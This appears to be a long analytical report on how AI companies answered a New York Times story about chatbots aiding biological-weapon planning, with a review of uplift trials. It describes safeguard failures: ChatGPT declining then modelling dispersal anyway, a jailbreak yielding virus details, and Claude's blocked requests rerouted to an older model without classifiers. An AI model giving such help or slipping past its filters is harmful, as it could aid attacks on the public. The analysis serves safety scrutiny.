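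Her remark is also the closest any of the companies came to answering Esvelt's industry-wide proposal. Dance reports that Esvelt wants AI companies to censor a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. Anthropic already had a small version of this arrangement in its exemptions for vetted biologists, and OpenAI had been developing one. Neither company said publicly whether it would go as far as Esvelt suggested.

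An Anthropic spokesperson told Inc. that the specific transcripts in the Times story "don't provide actionable assistance". This is a broader claim about harm than Sanderford's comment on the toxin, but Inc. did not report any reasoning about individual transcripts. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic recognised the risk and wanted to build the right protections while allowing AI to support research and medical advances.

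Most of the statement was about safeguards. According to Sarkari Forms, the spokesperson said that:

- Anthropic's usage policy prohibits people from using its models for biological harm.
- The latest models have stronger safeguards, including more aggressive refusal thresholds and better classifiers.
- Anthropic works with experts to simulate how its models respond to hostile users.
- It tests the models for jailbreaks both before and after launch.

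The usage policy is the weakest of these protections, since an attacker is unlikely to obey it. It gives Anthropic grounds for closing an account, but only if the company can tell what the user intends. Esvelt sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist when he questioned chatbots, and an attacker could do the same. Anthropic's comments in Inc. on classifiers and testing agree with what it had already published. But in them the company said only that it does this work, and the comments don't include how often the classifiers miss a dangerous answer.

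Anthropic defended its fallback slightly differently to the two outlets. Sanderford told the Times that the company deliberately sends blocked conversations to older models because they are less likely to provide harmful information. The spokesperson told Inc. that the older models "would not provide meaningful uplift". This is a stronger claim, because a model that is less likely to provide harmful information could still do so occasionally. The statement to Inc. also implies that Claude's description of how the crop microbe could destroy thousands of acres would not have made anyone significantly more dangerous. Anthropic did not say in either article whether it had tested the older models on crop diseases. Its safeguards prioritised agents that could cause a pandemic, so its confidence may come mainly from tests on those agents.

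The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been much less reassuring about biology in general. The Times quoted a January 2026 essay in which he called it "by far the area I'm most worried about", because of its destructive potential and because it is hard to defend against. This is compatible with what Sanderford said, since Amodei was writing about the risks of AI development, and a person can take those very seriously and still think that a particular recipe for sterilising rodents would not help someone commit murder.

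### OpenAI

OpenAI's comments were the shortest. A spokesperson told the Times that the weather-balloon example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". She also said the company works closely with biologists and the government to add appropriate safeguards to its products.

Unlike the joint denial, the comment on the balloon is about uplift, meaning an increase in someone's ability to cause harm. The comment could be true even if there were a small increase, as long as it was not meaningful. OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology also refers to meaningful help, so the spokesperson was in effect denying that the conversation showed the kind of danger that OpenAI's strongest biological safeguards are meant to prevent.

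She did not explain why ChatGPT had refused to model the spread of biological material and then modelled drifting pollen anyway. Either the calculation was harmless and the refusal was unnecessary, or it was risky and ChatGPT's safeguards failed partway through the conversation. Her comment fits the view that it was harmless, but the Times did not report that OpenAI regarded the refusal as a mistake or planned to change anything.

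Besides the calculation, ChatGPT explained how to use the balloon, which is closer to planning an attack than working out where pollen would drift is. OpenAI gave one answer for the whole example, so we do not know whether it would defend the explanation on the same grounds.

When the Times described its successful jailbreak, the spokesperson said that OpenAI regularly monitored for jailbreaking vulnerabilities. This may well be true, but it does not contradict the test, which used what the Times called a standard approach. A company that monitors regularly might be expected to know about such approaches. OpenAI did not say whether it had known about this one or had since blocked it, or whether the details that ChatGPT gave about the virus were dangerous. The joint denial does not settle whether they were dangerous, because the newspaper's test was not among the chats that scientists had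 shared.

OpenAI did not respond to Inc.'s request for comment. Neither did xAI, whose chatbot Grok the article also discussed.

Another reason for caution is that the Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement while reporting on the safety of the company's product. The newspaper disclosed the lawsuit immediately after the joint denial. The lawsuit did not prevent OpenAI from commenting on the balloon, the jailbreak and the case in India. It is also a poor reason to dismiss the transcripts, which came from scientists and which the Times showed to seven outside experts.

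### The arrest in India

The one criminal case in the Times article concerns a physician whom police in Gujarat accused of plotting an attack with ricin, a toxin found in castor beans. The Times dated his arrest to August 2025, but police arrested him on 7 November. The Week's *Gujarat ATS nabs three consipiring to carry out terror attack* (2025), a news agency report published two days later, attributes the date to Sunil Joshi, a senior officer in the state's Anti-Terrorist Squad. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* gives the same day, and India's National Investigation Agency, which took over the case in January 2026, also places the arrest in November.

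The correction affects how much time the suspect had to encounter OpenAI's High safeguards, which the company introduced with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. He would have had only a few weeks before an arrest in August, but more than three months before an arrest in November. The accounts of the case do not say when he used ChatGPT or which model answered him, so he may never have encountered the safeguards.

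OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that, based on public reports, the man had used ChatGPT to seek information that was already accessible online. Google's spokesperson said the company did not have enough information to comment. The "AI-powered Google searches" the Times mentioned could mean the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results, or some other Google product. Google did not say which it was, or whether it was trying to find out.

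The public reports give OpenAI some support. Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that the suspect used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to obtain them, while his handler in the Islamic State group gave him detailed instructions for preparing the toxin. The assessment is a digest of Indian news coverage that an intelligence company produced with its own software, so it is weak evidence of what happened, but it shows what the Indian press had reported by mid-November. Someone asking where to buy ordinary materials could probably have found the answer without a chatbot.

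OpenAI's reply covers only the information the man looked for, but a chatbot can also organise what it finds, answer follow-up questions and correct a user's mistakes. *The Indian Express*, which Inc. cites, reported that officials had recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. The press accounts do not reproduce the conversations, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can use them to show whether ChatGPT helped him in these ways.

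OpenAI may have had a better source than the newspapers, because ChatGPT runs on the company's servers. It could perhaps have found the man's conversations if it could identify his account and he had not deleted them. The spokesperson did not say whether the company had looked for them, whether its monitors had flagged him, or whether its staff had suspended the account. The answers would have been some evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards against prolonged misuse work. A company has good reasons to say little about an open terrorism investigation, but the Times did not report that OpenAI gave this as its reason.

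It is also unclear how close the man came to having a weapon. Joshi told reporters that the man had done research, obtained equipment and raw materials, and begun the initial processing. An official close to the investigation told ThePrint that the man had not finished making the poison and that forensic scientists were still testing its purity, but that the process "seemed to be perfect". The man had a medical degree and, according to press accounts, a handler to instruct him, so it would be hard to isolate what ChatGPT contributed.

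On 5 May 2026, six days after the Times article, the National Investigation Agency announced charges against the physician and two other men. South First's *NIA files charges against three, including Hyderabad doctor, over bioterrorism conspiracy* (2026) quotes the agency as saying the accused worked under the guidance of foreign handlers. Neither that account nor News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), from the public broadcaster, mentions ChatGPT or any other AI tool, though the charge sheet itself may go into more detail.

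### How other outlets changed the replies

Several outlets summarised the Times article, and some changed what the companies had said. Wilkins described an OpenAI spokesperson as arguing that "this kind of expert stress testing" did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, but the spokesperson had been talking only about the weather-balloon example. Wilkins's version would be a strange claim for OpenAI to make, since the company relies on experts to test its models.

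The Futurism article also put Sanderford's comment in a different context. Wilkins wrote mainly about Relman and did not mention the rodent toxin, so Sanderford appears to be dismissing the plan to release a modified pathogen in a transit system. She was actually answering Esvelt about a recipe that Claude had written. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commented on Relman's account in the Times.

SFist reported that all three companies argued that the answers reflected publicly available information. But in the Times, Google made this argument about Gemini, OpenAI made it only about the suspect in India, and Sanderford did not make it. The argument would have been difficult to apply to the toxin, which the newspaper described as novel.

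Inc. blurred the same distinction. In the text on Sarkari Forms, the magazine attributes the public-availability argument to AI companies in general and writes that Anthropic "echoed Google's sentiment". But the Anthropic statement it quotes is about whether the transcripts gave actionable help, and does not mention public availability. If part of a transcript appeared nowhere online, that would be evidence against Google's claim, but Anthropic's could still be true, because new information can be too vague or inaccurate to use.

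Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* was more careful with OpenAI's remark, presenting it as a comment on the balloon example. But according to the summary below its headline, the companies said that "the tools do not provide enough information to cause real-world harm". The companies had said this about the chats shared with the Times. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have said it about their chatbots in general, given their reasons for adopting stronger safeguards. Ynetnews also reported the arrest in India but left out OpenAI's and Google's comments on it.

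Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026), a short summary from 3 May, omitted the companies' replies, in which they disputed the danger of the transcripts. It did note that AI companies promote the technology's medical benefits, and it quoted Amodei's warning about biology.

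## Which versions were tested, and what had been fixed

Google argued that its newest models were safer than the ones the scientists had used, while Anthropic argued that its older models were safe to fall back on because they were less able to help an attacker. Both could be right, since a new model may refuse more often but give better help when it does answer. Both arguments are hard to check because the Times did not name the models that answered.

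| Example | Model that answered | Reported fix | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for releasing a pathogen in a transit system | Unreleased chatbot from an unnamed company | The company added some safeguards | Relman |
| Livestock diseases; airport security | "Earlier" Gemini model | The model had left the Gemini app | Google |
| Virus protocol | Deep Research, model unnamed | The newest models would refuse | Google |
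| Toxin to sterilise rodents | Claude, model unnamed | None | – |
| Crop microbe | Older Claude model, probably Sonnet 4 | A newer model refuses, but users can switch to an older one | Esvelt, and the Times from its own test |
| Weather balloon | ChatGPT, model unnamed | None | – |
| Lethal virus, after a jailbreak | ChatGPT, model unnamed | None | – |

Neither the companies nor the scientists gave a date for any of these fixes.

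### The chatbot that Relman tested

Relman is the only source for the changes to the chatbot he tested in the summer of 2025. He does not describe the safeguards he found insufficient in the text The Star reprinted. The Times does not say whether he retested the chatbot after the changes, so his opinion may come from a second round of testing or only from what the company told him.

No company appears to have commented publicly on the case, though Relman's confidentiality agreement presumably would not stop the company involved from explaining what it changed. The date does little to identify the product, since Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August.

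### ChatGPT

OpenAI did not say which version of ChatGPT had answered in either example or claim to have fixed anything. It considered the weather balloon conversation harmless, which would explain why it reported no fix for that example, but not why it did not say whether it had fixed the jailbreak.

The Times does not say when Esvelt had his conversation about the balloon, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's High safeguards were in force. If he had it in the spring of 2025, before OpenAI introduced them, the model may have had weaker protection, and the example would be out of date as evidence about ChatGPT in 2026. If he had it in early 2026, the safeguards were probably in force and did not stop ChatGPT from continuing after it had refused.

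The newspaper's jailbreak was probably more recent. In describing it, the Times says the April 2023 White House demonstration took place "nearly three years ago", which suggests the reporters wrote the passage in early 2026. By then ChatGPT's leading models had the High safeguards, but the Times may have used a less advanced one.

### The earlier Gemini model

Google told the Times that Esvelt's Gemini chats came from an earlier model. In its statement to Inc., as reproduced by Sarkari Forms, Google added that the model was no longer available in the Gemini app and that new models had additional safety features. Google did not name the model, and several models fit its description.

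In May 2025, the Gemini app offered 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into ‘preview’* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro arrived in November. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3 Pro rolling out to Android as iPhone app gets redesign* describes a menu with only 3 Pro and 2.5 Flash, so 2.5 Pro was already gone. The last of the Gemini 2 models left the menu on 17 December, when Google labelled the whole menu "Gemini 3", according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app adds 3 Flash ‘Fast’ and ‘Thinking’ models, with 3 ‘Pro’* (2025). The version tested could also have been Gemini 3 Pro. Google announced its successor, 3.1 Pro, in *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in February's Gemini Drop* (2026), and 3.1 Pro had probably replaced it in the app by late April.

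A model removed from the app can remain available to developers, who pay to build their own software on it. On 1 May 2026, Google's list of model versions for cloud customers still had Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash among the latest stable models. Google planned to retire them no earlier than 16 October and to shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. Gemini 3 Pro was available for a much shorter time. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, Google told developers that it would discontinue the model on 9 March on two of its services, the Gemini API and Google AI Studio.

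Developers could therefore still use the model on the day the article appeared if it was a Gemini 2 model, but probably not if it was Gemini 3 Pro. This is only a guess, but Google's wording fits a Gemini 2 model slightly better, since a spokesperson would have little reason to mention the app specifically if the company had withdrawn the model everywhere.

Removing a model from the app protects people to some extent, because most of the public never uses a developer service. But having to open a developer account would probably not deter someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. Google did not say it had changed how the older model answered developers, though it may have added filters without announcing them. It later restricted access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. People in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported that the company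 was turning away new users by July 2026, well before the October date.

### What "more serious" leaves out

The only answers Google claimed to have fixed were those to the "more serious" inquiries. The Times identifies only one of these, the request for the virus protocol, and does not explain how Google separated them from the rest.

The phrase implies that the newest models might still answer some less serious requests. Esvelt's questions about livestock diseases and airport security may be among these, because Google had determined that the answers were harmless. Many readers would want a chatbot to refuse to explain how to get a biological weapon through airport security, even if Google's biologists considered the answer harmless. Google did not say whether its newest models would refuse.

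The claim about the protocol also rests on Google's word. The Times reports putting the crop microbe request to a newer Claude model, but it does not report putting the protocol request to a newer Google model. Immediately after Google's claim, the newspaper cites a report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts. Both can be true, since a model can refuse one notorious request and still answer many similar ones. A few developers who replied to Google's notice about Gemini 3 Pro complained that its successor was more restrictive, but they were discussing storytelling and role-play, so their complaints provide little evidence about biology.

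The protocol came from Deep Research, a tool built on a Gemini model. In May 2025 the app listed it as "Deep Research with 2.5 Pro". The Times does not say when the Midwestern scientist used it, or which model the tool was running on by April 2026. If Google had moved Deep Research to one of its newest models, the refusals would presumably apply there too; otherwise, the same request might still have worked.

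### The older model that Claude offered

The crop microbe is the only example in which the Times describes checking a fix itself. Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to block the subject. The adjustment worked on the newer model, but Claude offered an older model instead, and the Times got its answer from that one. Esvelt did not say when Anthropic made the adjustment. The company may have acted on a warning from Esvelt, who told the Times that companies can't fix problems no expert warns them about.

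That older model was probably Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, from September 2025, that its classifiers might sometimes flag normal content, and that it had made it easy to continue an interrupted conversation with Sonnet 4, "a model that poses a lower CBRN risk". Its support page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* gives the same option to people who believe the filters blocked a legitimate request. According to the page, Sonnet 4 "uses different safety measures and may be able to help".

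Those pages are about Sonnet 4.5. By April 2026 Anthropic had newer models, but its app was still offering Sonnet 4 when it paused a chat. Around 9 May, in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a user called pell described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a vaccine. The app paused the chat and showed a notice that included "Continue your chat with Sonnet 4". Another user in the same discussion had asked Sonnet 4.6 to forecast the spread of a disease and quoted an almost identical notice. This was less than two weeks after the Times article, and the notice closely matches the newspaper's description of its own test. It doesn't prove that the Times was offered Sonnet 4, because the newspaper may have run its test earlier, but no other model is better supported by the evidence.

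Sonnet 4 ran under ASL-2, so anyone who accepted the offer was no longer subject to the classifiers. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advises developers to automate this switch with software that detects a blocked request, retries it with Sonnet 4 and logs the incident so they can look for patterns in the false alarms. A person using an app built this way might not know that a filter had blocked their request.

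Anthropic closed this route soon after the article, but not because of it. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic told developers on 14 April 2026, two weeks before the Times published, that it would retire Sonnet 4. The model stayed available on Anthropic's developer platforms until 15 June. Amazon and Google, which also sell access to Claude, set some of their own retirement dates.

Anthropic did not claim to have stopped Claude from giving the rodent toxin recipe. It told Inc. that its latest models have stronger safeguards, which may apply to that recipe, but the Times does not say which Claude model wrote it or whether anyone tried the request again.

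### The argument for falling back to an older model

Anthropic told Inc. that it calibrates its safeguards to what each model can do. On this view, a conversation is blocked because the newer model might be too helpful with the subject, and a weaker model can take over the conversation because its help would be less useful to an attacker.

Falling back to a slightly worse model helps harmless users, who probably make up nearly all of those who get blocked. Anthropic's support page says the filters are meant to stop extended work towards a weapon and not "general scientific discussion". But pell could ask about the virus itself without trouble and was blocked again on returning to the vaccine. Anthropic had reduced false alarms to a tenth of their original level by September 2025, but mistakes like this still happened eight months later. If the filters stop 1,000 conversations and only one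 is with an attacker, the fallback gives 999 harmless users an answer they would otherwise lose, but it also gives the attacker one.

How much this helps the attacker depends on how likely the older model is to answer and how much uplift the answer gives. If the uplift is close to zero, the fallback is safe even if the older model never refuses, so a low refusal rate doesn't refute Anthropic's argument. The refusal rate alone would establish the argument only if the model refused nearly every time.

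Sanderford argued that older models are less likely to provide harmful information. Her claim makes more sense if she meant that they have less harmful information to give, rather than that they refuse more, since the Times found the opposite with the crop microbe. That reading is also closer to what Anthropic told Inc., that the older models would not provide meaningful uplift.

Anthropic had some evidence for this. In its trial on planning a biological weapon, Sonnet 4 helped people much less than Opus 4 did and was well below the company's threshold. But the plans of people who used Sonnet 4 still scored 70% higher than those of the internet group, so "no meaningful uplift" here has to mean some uplift, but less than Anthropic's threshold.

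The trial's result is also an average over a long and difficult task. An older model can be much worse at working out why an experiment failed but still repeat what textbooks say about a plant disease just as well. The Times asked about the conditions in which a microbe would do the most damage to a crop, and much of the answer may be standard plant pathology. If Sonnet 4 could explain that material as well as the newer model, switching models would not have reduced the attacker's uplift. A summary of the biology tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists trials on acquiring weapons, virology tasks, questions about biological weapons and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, but does not mention a test on crop diseases.

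Anthropic had no obvious reason to block the answer about the microbe on the newer model unless the answer was dangerous. If it was dangerous, the fallback undid the adjustment that Esvelt described.

Anthropic could reply that it blocks the subject on newer models because of where the conversation might lead. Knowing which weather suits a crop disease is much easier than growing the microbe, keeping it alive and spreading it over farmland. If a newer model can help with those later steps and Sonnet 4 can't, it is reasonable to stop the newer model early and let Sonnet 4 explain the basics. This is the strongest argument for the fallback, and it fits the stated purpose of the filters, but it depends on Sonnet 4 being poor at the later steps for crop diseases in particular, and Anthropic has not published evidence of that. The company could find out by asking both models the same questions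 with the classifiers turned off and having plant pathologists grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

The switch also happens in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's support page describes using Sonnet 4 for the rest of the chat, so the older model presumably has access to the newer model's earlier replies. If those replies had already solved a difficult step, tests of Sonnet 4 on its own would underestimate how much help the user could get.

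Withdrawing the offer alone would not have solved the problem, because developers could choose Sonnet 4 directly until June. Anthropic's more important decision was to keep an older model available without classifiers, and the offer mainly made that model easier to find. Anthropic could have added classifiers to Sonnet 4, but they would probably have blocked many of the same harmless questions that the newer models had blocked.

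The argument also needs rechecking whenever Anthropic retires a fallback model, because the replacement is likely to be more capable. A model can be weaker than the newest one and still give an attacker more help than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic later made the same argument for a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, whose blocked biology requests it sent to Opus 5.

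## Could the conversations have helped someone cause harm?

The companies said the conversations lacked the detail to let someone cause harm, but whether that is true depends on how much training the person has. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory would need a chatbot to supply almost everything, whereas a virologist might need only one missing idea. The outside experts who commented on the conversations worried mainly about people with training, but most of the published research is about people without it.

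### What the outside experts thought

Moritz Hanke said that some of the chatbots' strategies for spreading infection were "remarkably creative and realistic", according to the text The Star reprinted. He was judging ideas for an attack, and a chatbot can produce realistic ones without being able to explain how to make the pathogen. Jens Kuhn was concerned about the chats on logistics, including the one about the weather balloon, because trained biologists could use them to think up an attack and improve their plans. In his view, experienced attackers often have less trouble making a virus than "turning it into a weapon".

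If Kuhn is right, ChatGPT's explanation of the balloon dealt with the step where a trained attacker most needs help. That would count against OpenAI's view that the example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, but not refute it, because help with brainstorming may add very little. The Times does not report whether Kuhn or Hanke compared the answers with what a biologist could have found in an afternoon of searching.

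Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York who once worked at a Defense Department laboratory, was more sceptical about amateurs. He compared viruses to the finest clocks and asked whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take apart and reassemble a Swiss watch. But he also said that AI in the hands of experienced actors concerned him, so his doubts support the companies' claim only for novices.

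### The first trials

Uplift studies try to replace such judgements with measurements. OpenAI published an early one in January 2024, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. All had internet access, and some also had GPT-4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the result as at most a mild improvement in accuracy. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. The review also covers an exercise in which RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a chatbot.

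Those results are now mostly of historical interest. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored more than twice as high as the internet group. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The same table lists no human uplift trial for Google DeepMind or OpenAI as of July 2025. Google therefore had less public evidence of this kind than Anthropic when it called the Gemini answers harmless, though it may have had unpublished results.

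Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a study closer to the request that the Midwestern scientist made to Deep Research. It asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus in the laboratory. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. The institute did not publish the actual percentages.

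*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems solved on a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

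*Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter article, notes that accuracy rose from only about 5% to 17%. These rounded averages give a ratio nearer 3.4, so the headline figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The increase is large either way, but the novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong, and someone who got most of the steps in a long protocol wrong would fail.

### The laboratory trial of novices

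*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what novices can do in a laboratory. The researchers, most of whom worked at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

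The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and received goals but no protocols, so they had to work out the method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks made up the core of the process for building a virus from a known genetic sequence:

- growing human cells and keeping them alive (cell culture)
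- assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning)
- producing a virus, in this case a harmless one used in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

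Hong and colleagues had expected more people to succeed when they planned the trial, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a companion survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

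The results for individual tasks slightly favour AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

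After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore most likely helped modestly. It may not have helped, but a very large benefit is unlikely for these people, these models and this length of time.

These results support the companies with regard to beginners. If eight weeks of access to several unfiltered chatbots did not noticeably help novices build a harmless virus, a single conversation would probably not have enabled a novice to build a dangerous one. The novices also did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials without attracting attention, as an attacker would, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones.

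In other ways, an attacker might do better than the trial's participants, who could not study the tasks outside the sessions, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks. The models have also improved since the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

No comparable laboratory trial with newer models appears to have come out by December 2026. The AI company Reflection described the latest trial of novices in its *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026. Twenty people planned how to reconstruct a virus, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Ten participants used Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model from another developer. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Because both groups used AI, the study could help show whether Beam added to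 an existing danger, but not how large that danger was. Reflection wrote that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Why test scores do not settle the matter

The Times article mentions research in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The research used the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test. To get a question right, a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The virologists averaged 22.1%, although their questions were in their own specialities.

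The novices in the laboratory trial had access to o3 but did not complete the core tasks more often. In a test question, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical language, but a beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details matter, or may not recognise that the chatbot's diagnosis is wrong. Zhang also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices were either not getting the models' best answers or not accepting them.

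The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot.

Scores have continued to rise. SecureBio, which created the virology test, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with the filters for biological content turned off. It reported a score of 52.0%, higher than that of any expert who had taken the test. But the increase from 43.8% to 52.0% is little help in estimating how much more harm a person could do, especially because the test leaves out openly hazardous material. Many other tests can no longer measure progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models quickly approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests related to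 biological risk.

SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 are more informative about the Times transcripts. Three SecureBio biologists with doctorates spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of the model, which usually withheld practical details and offered general guidance. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the model helped novices, but experienced people might still benefit from research direction and from learning where the bottlenecks were.

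The model's refusals were also sometimes incomplete. In SecureBio's automated tests, it would decline a task, suggest a safer alternative, and then include much of what it had declined to provide. Esvelt's balloon conversation with ChatGPT was similar. SecureBio tested the model without its filters, so the public version may have blocked some of these answers.

### The argument that the information was public

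Google said that the information in the Gemini chats was publicly available, and sceptics say the same about chatbots in general. The uplift trials directly test whether this makes the information harmless, because the comparison groups had the public internet. In the British protocol study and Anthropic's planning trial, the groups with AI did much better, which suggests that having a chatbot explain information is more useful than having access to it alone.

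Chatbots can help partly by gathering scattered information. Over a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected users in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the experts consistently reported that the model could condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session. A person can do that reading without AI, but has to know which fields to look in. Several of the experts said that the model helped users most in the fields they knew least about, although one warned that people are also worst at noticing errors outside their own field.

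Chatbots can correct errors as well as gather information. In its 2025 explanation of why it takes biological risk seriously, Anthropic argued that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck partway through an unfamiliar process. The best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on UK AISI's questions about troubleshooting experiments. UK AISI also reported that models can tailor a protocol to the reader's level of knowledge within seconds, while a human expert would need several hours to write one.

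However, chatbots also introduce errors, and a wrong answer could delay an attacker by weeks. In the laboratory trial, they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were about as likely to request the right ones. The experts who tested Mythos Preview complained that it stated speculation as confidently as established fact and built on users' mistaken ideas without challenging them.

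The argument that the information was already public is strongest for answers that need little gathering or correction, such as Gemini's ranking of livestock diseases. It is much weaker for the 8,000-word virus protocol, because most of the work of writing a protocol is choosing the steps, putting them in order and filling the gaps, even if each step came from a published paper.

### Tacit knowledge

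Palacios's Swiss watch comparison is an argument about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. For example, a laboratory worker learns how healthy cells look or how firmly to shake a tube. If making a virus depends on such skills, even a chatbot trained on every textbook couldn't teach someone everything they need to make one.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety assessments wrongly assume that tacit knowledge is essential to making biological weapons. They cited people who had done difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives for an attack in 2011. They also argued that much of the work of constructing a virus can be described in words, and that three models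 from 2024 could already describe it accurately for one virus.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn a dangerous skill alone, but making explosives is different from keeping cells alive and recovering a virus from them. A correct description is also not enough by itself. About 95% of the novices in the laboratory trial did not finish the core tasks, even though they could ask for descriptions as often as they liked.

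The trial nevertheless gives Brent and McKelvey some support. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher, even though it has a reputation for depending on tacit knowledge because it requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells. They may have succeeded partly because videos can demonstrate techniques that are hard to convey in text. In an earlier pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, all eight participants also did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks, with or without Claude.

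The novices had more trouble with molecular cloning, partly because they had to analyse sequences and choose the right DNA fragments, which the models of mid-2025 often got wrong. Better models could remove those obstacles without teaching anyone manual skill, so the low completion rate doesn't reliably measure how much protection tacit knowledge provides.

AISI reported that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It did not publish the tasks, the number of participants or the success rate of people without AI. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success in their cell culture task. Even where the link exists, heavier use may not be the cause, because persistent people may both ask more questions and be better at finishing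 experiments.

Machines could also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model wrote a program for a laboratory robot, which used it to join pieces of DNA. The robot handled liquids for one step of a long process, and someone still had to own the robot and keep it supplied.

### Trained scientists

Trained people can ask more precise questions and notice more wrong answers, so AI might help them more than it helps novices. OpenAI's 2024 study provided weak evidence of this. With GPT-4, biologists with doctorates scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither increase was statistically significant.

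Anthropic has since tested trained biologists several times. In one trial, it gave people with doctorates but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
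|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
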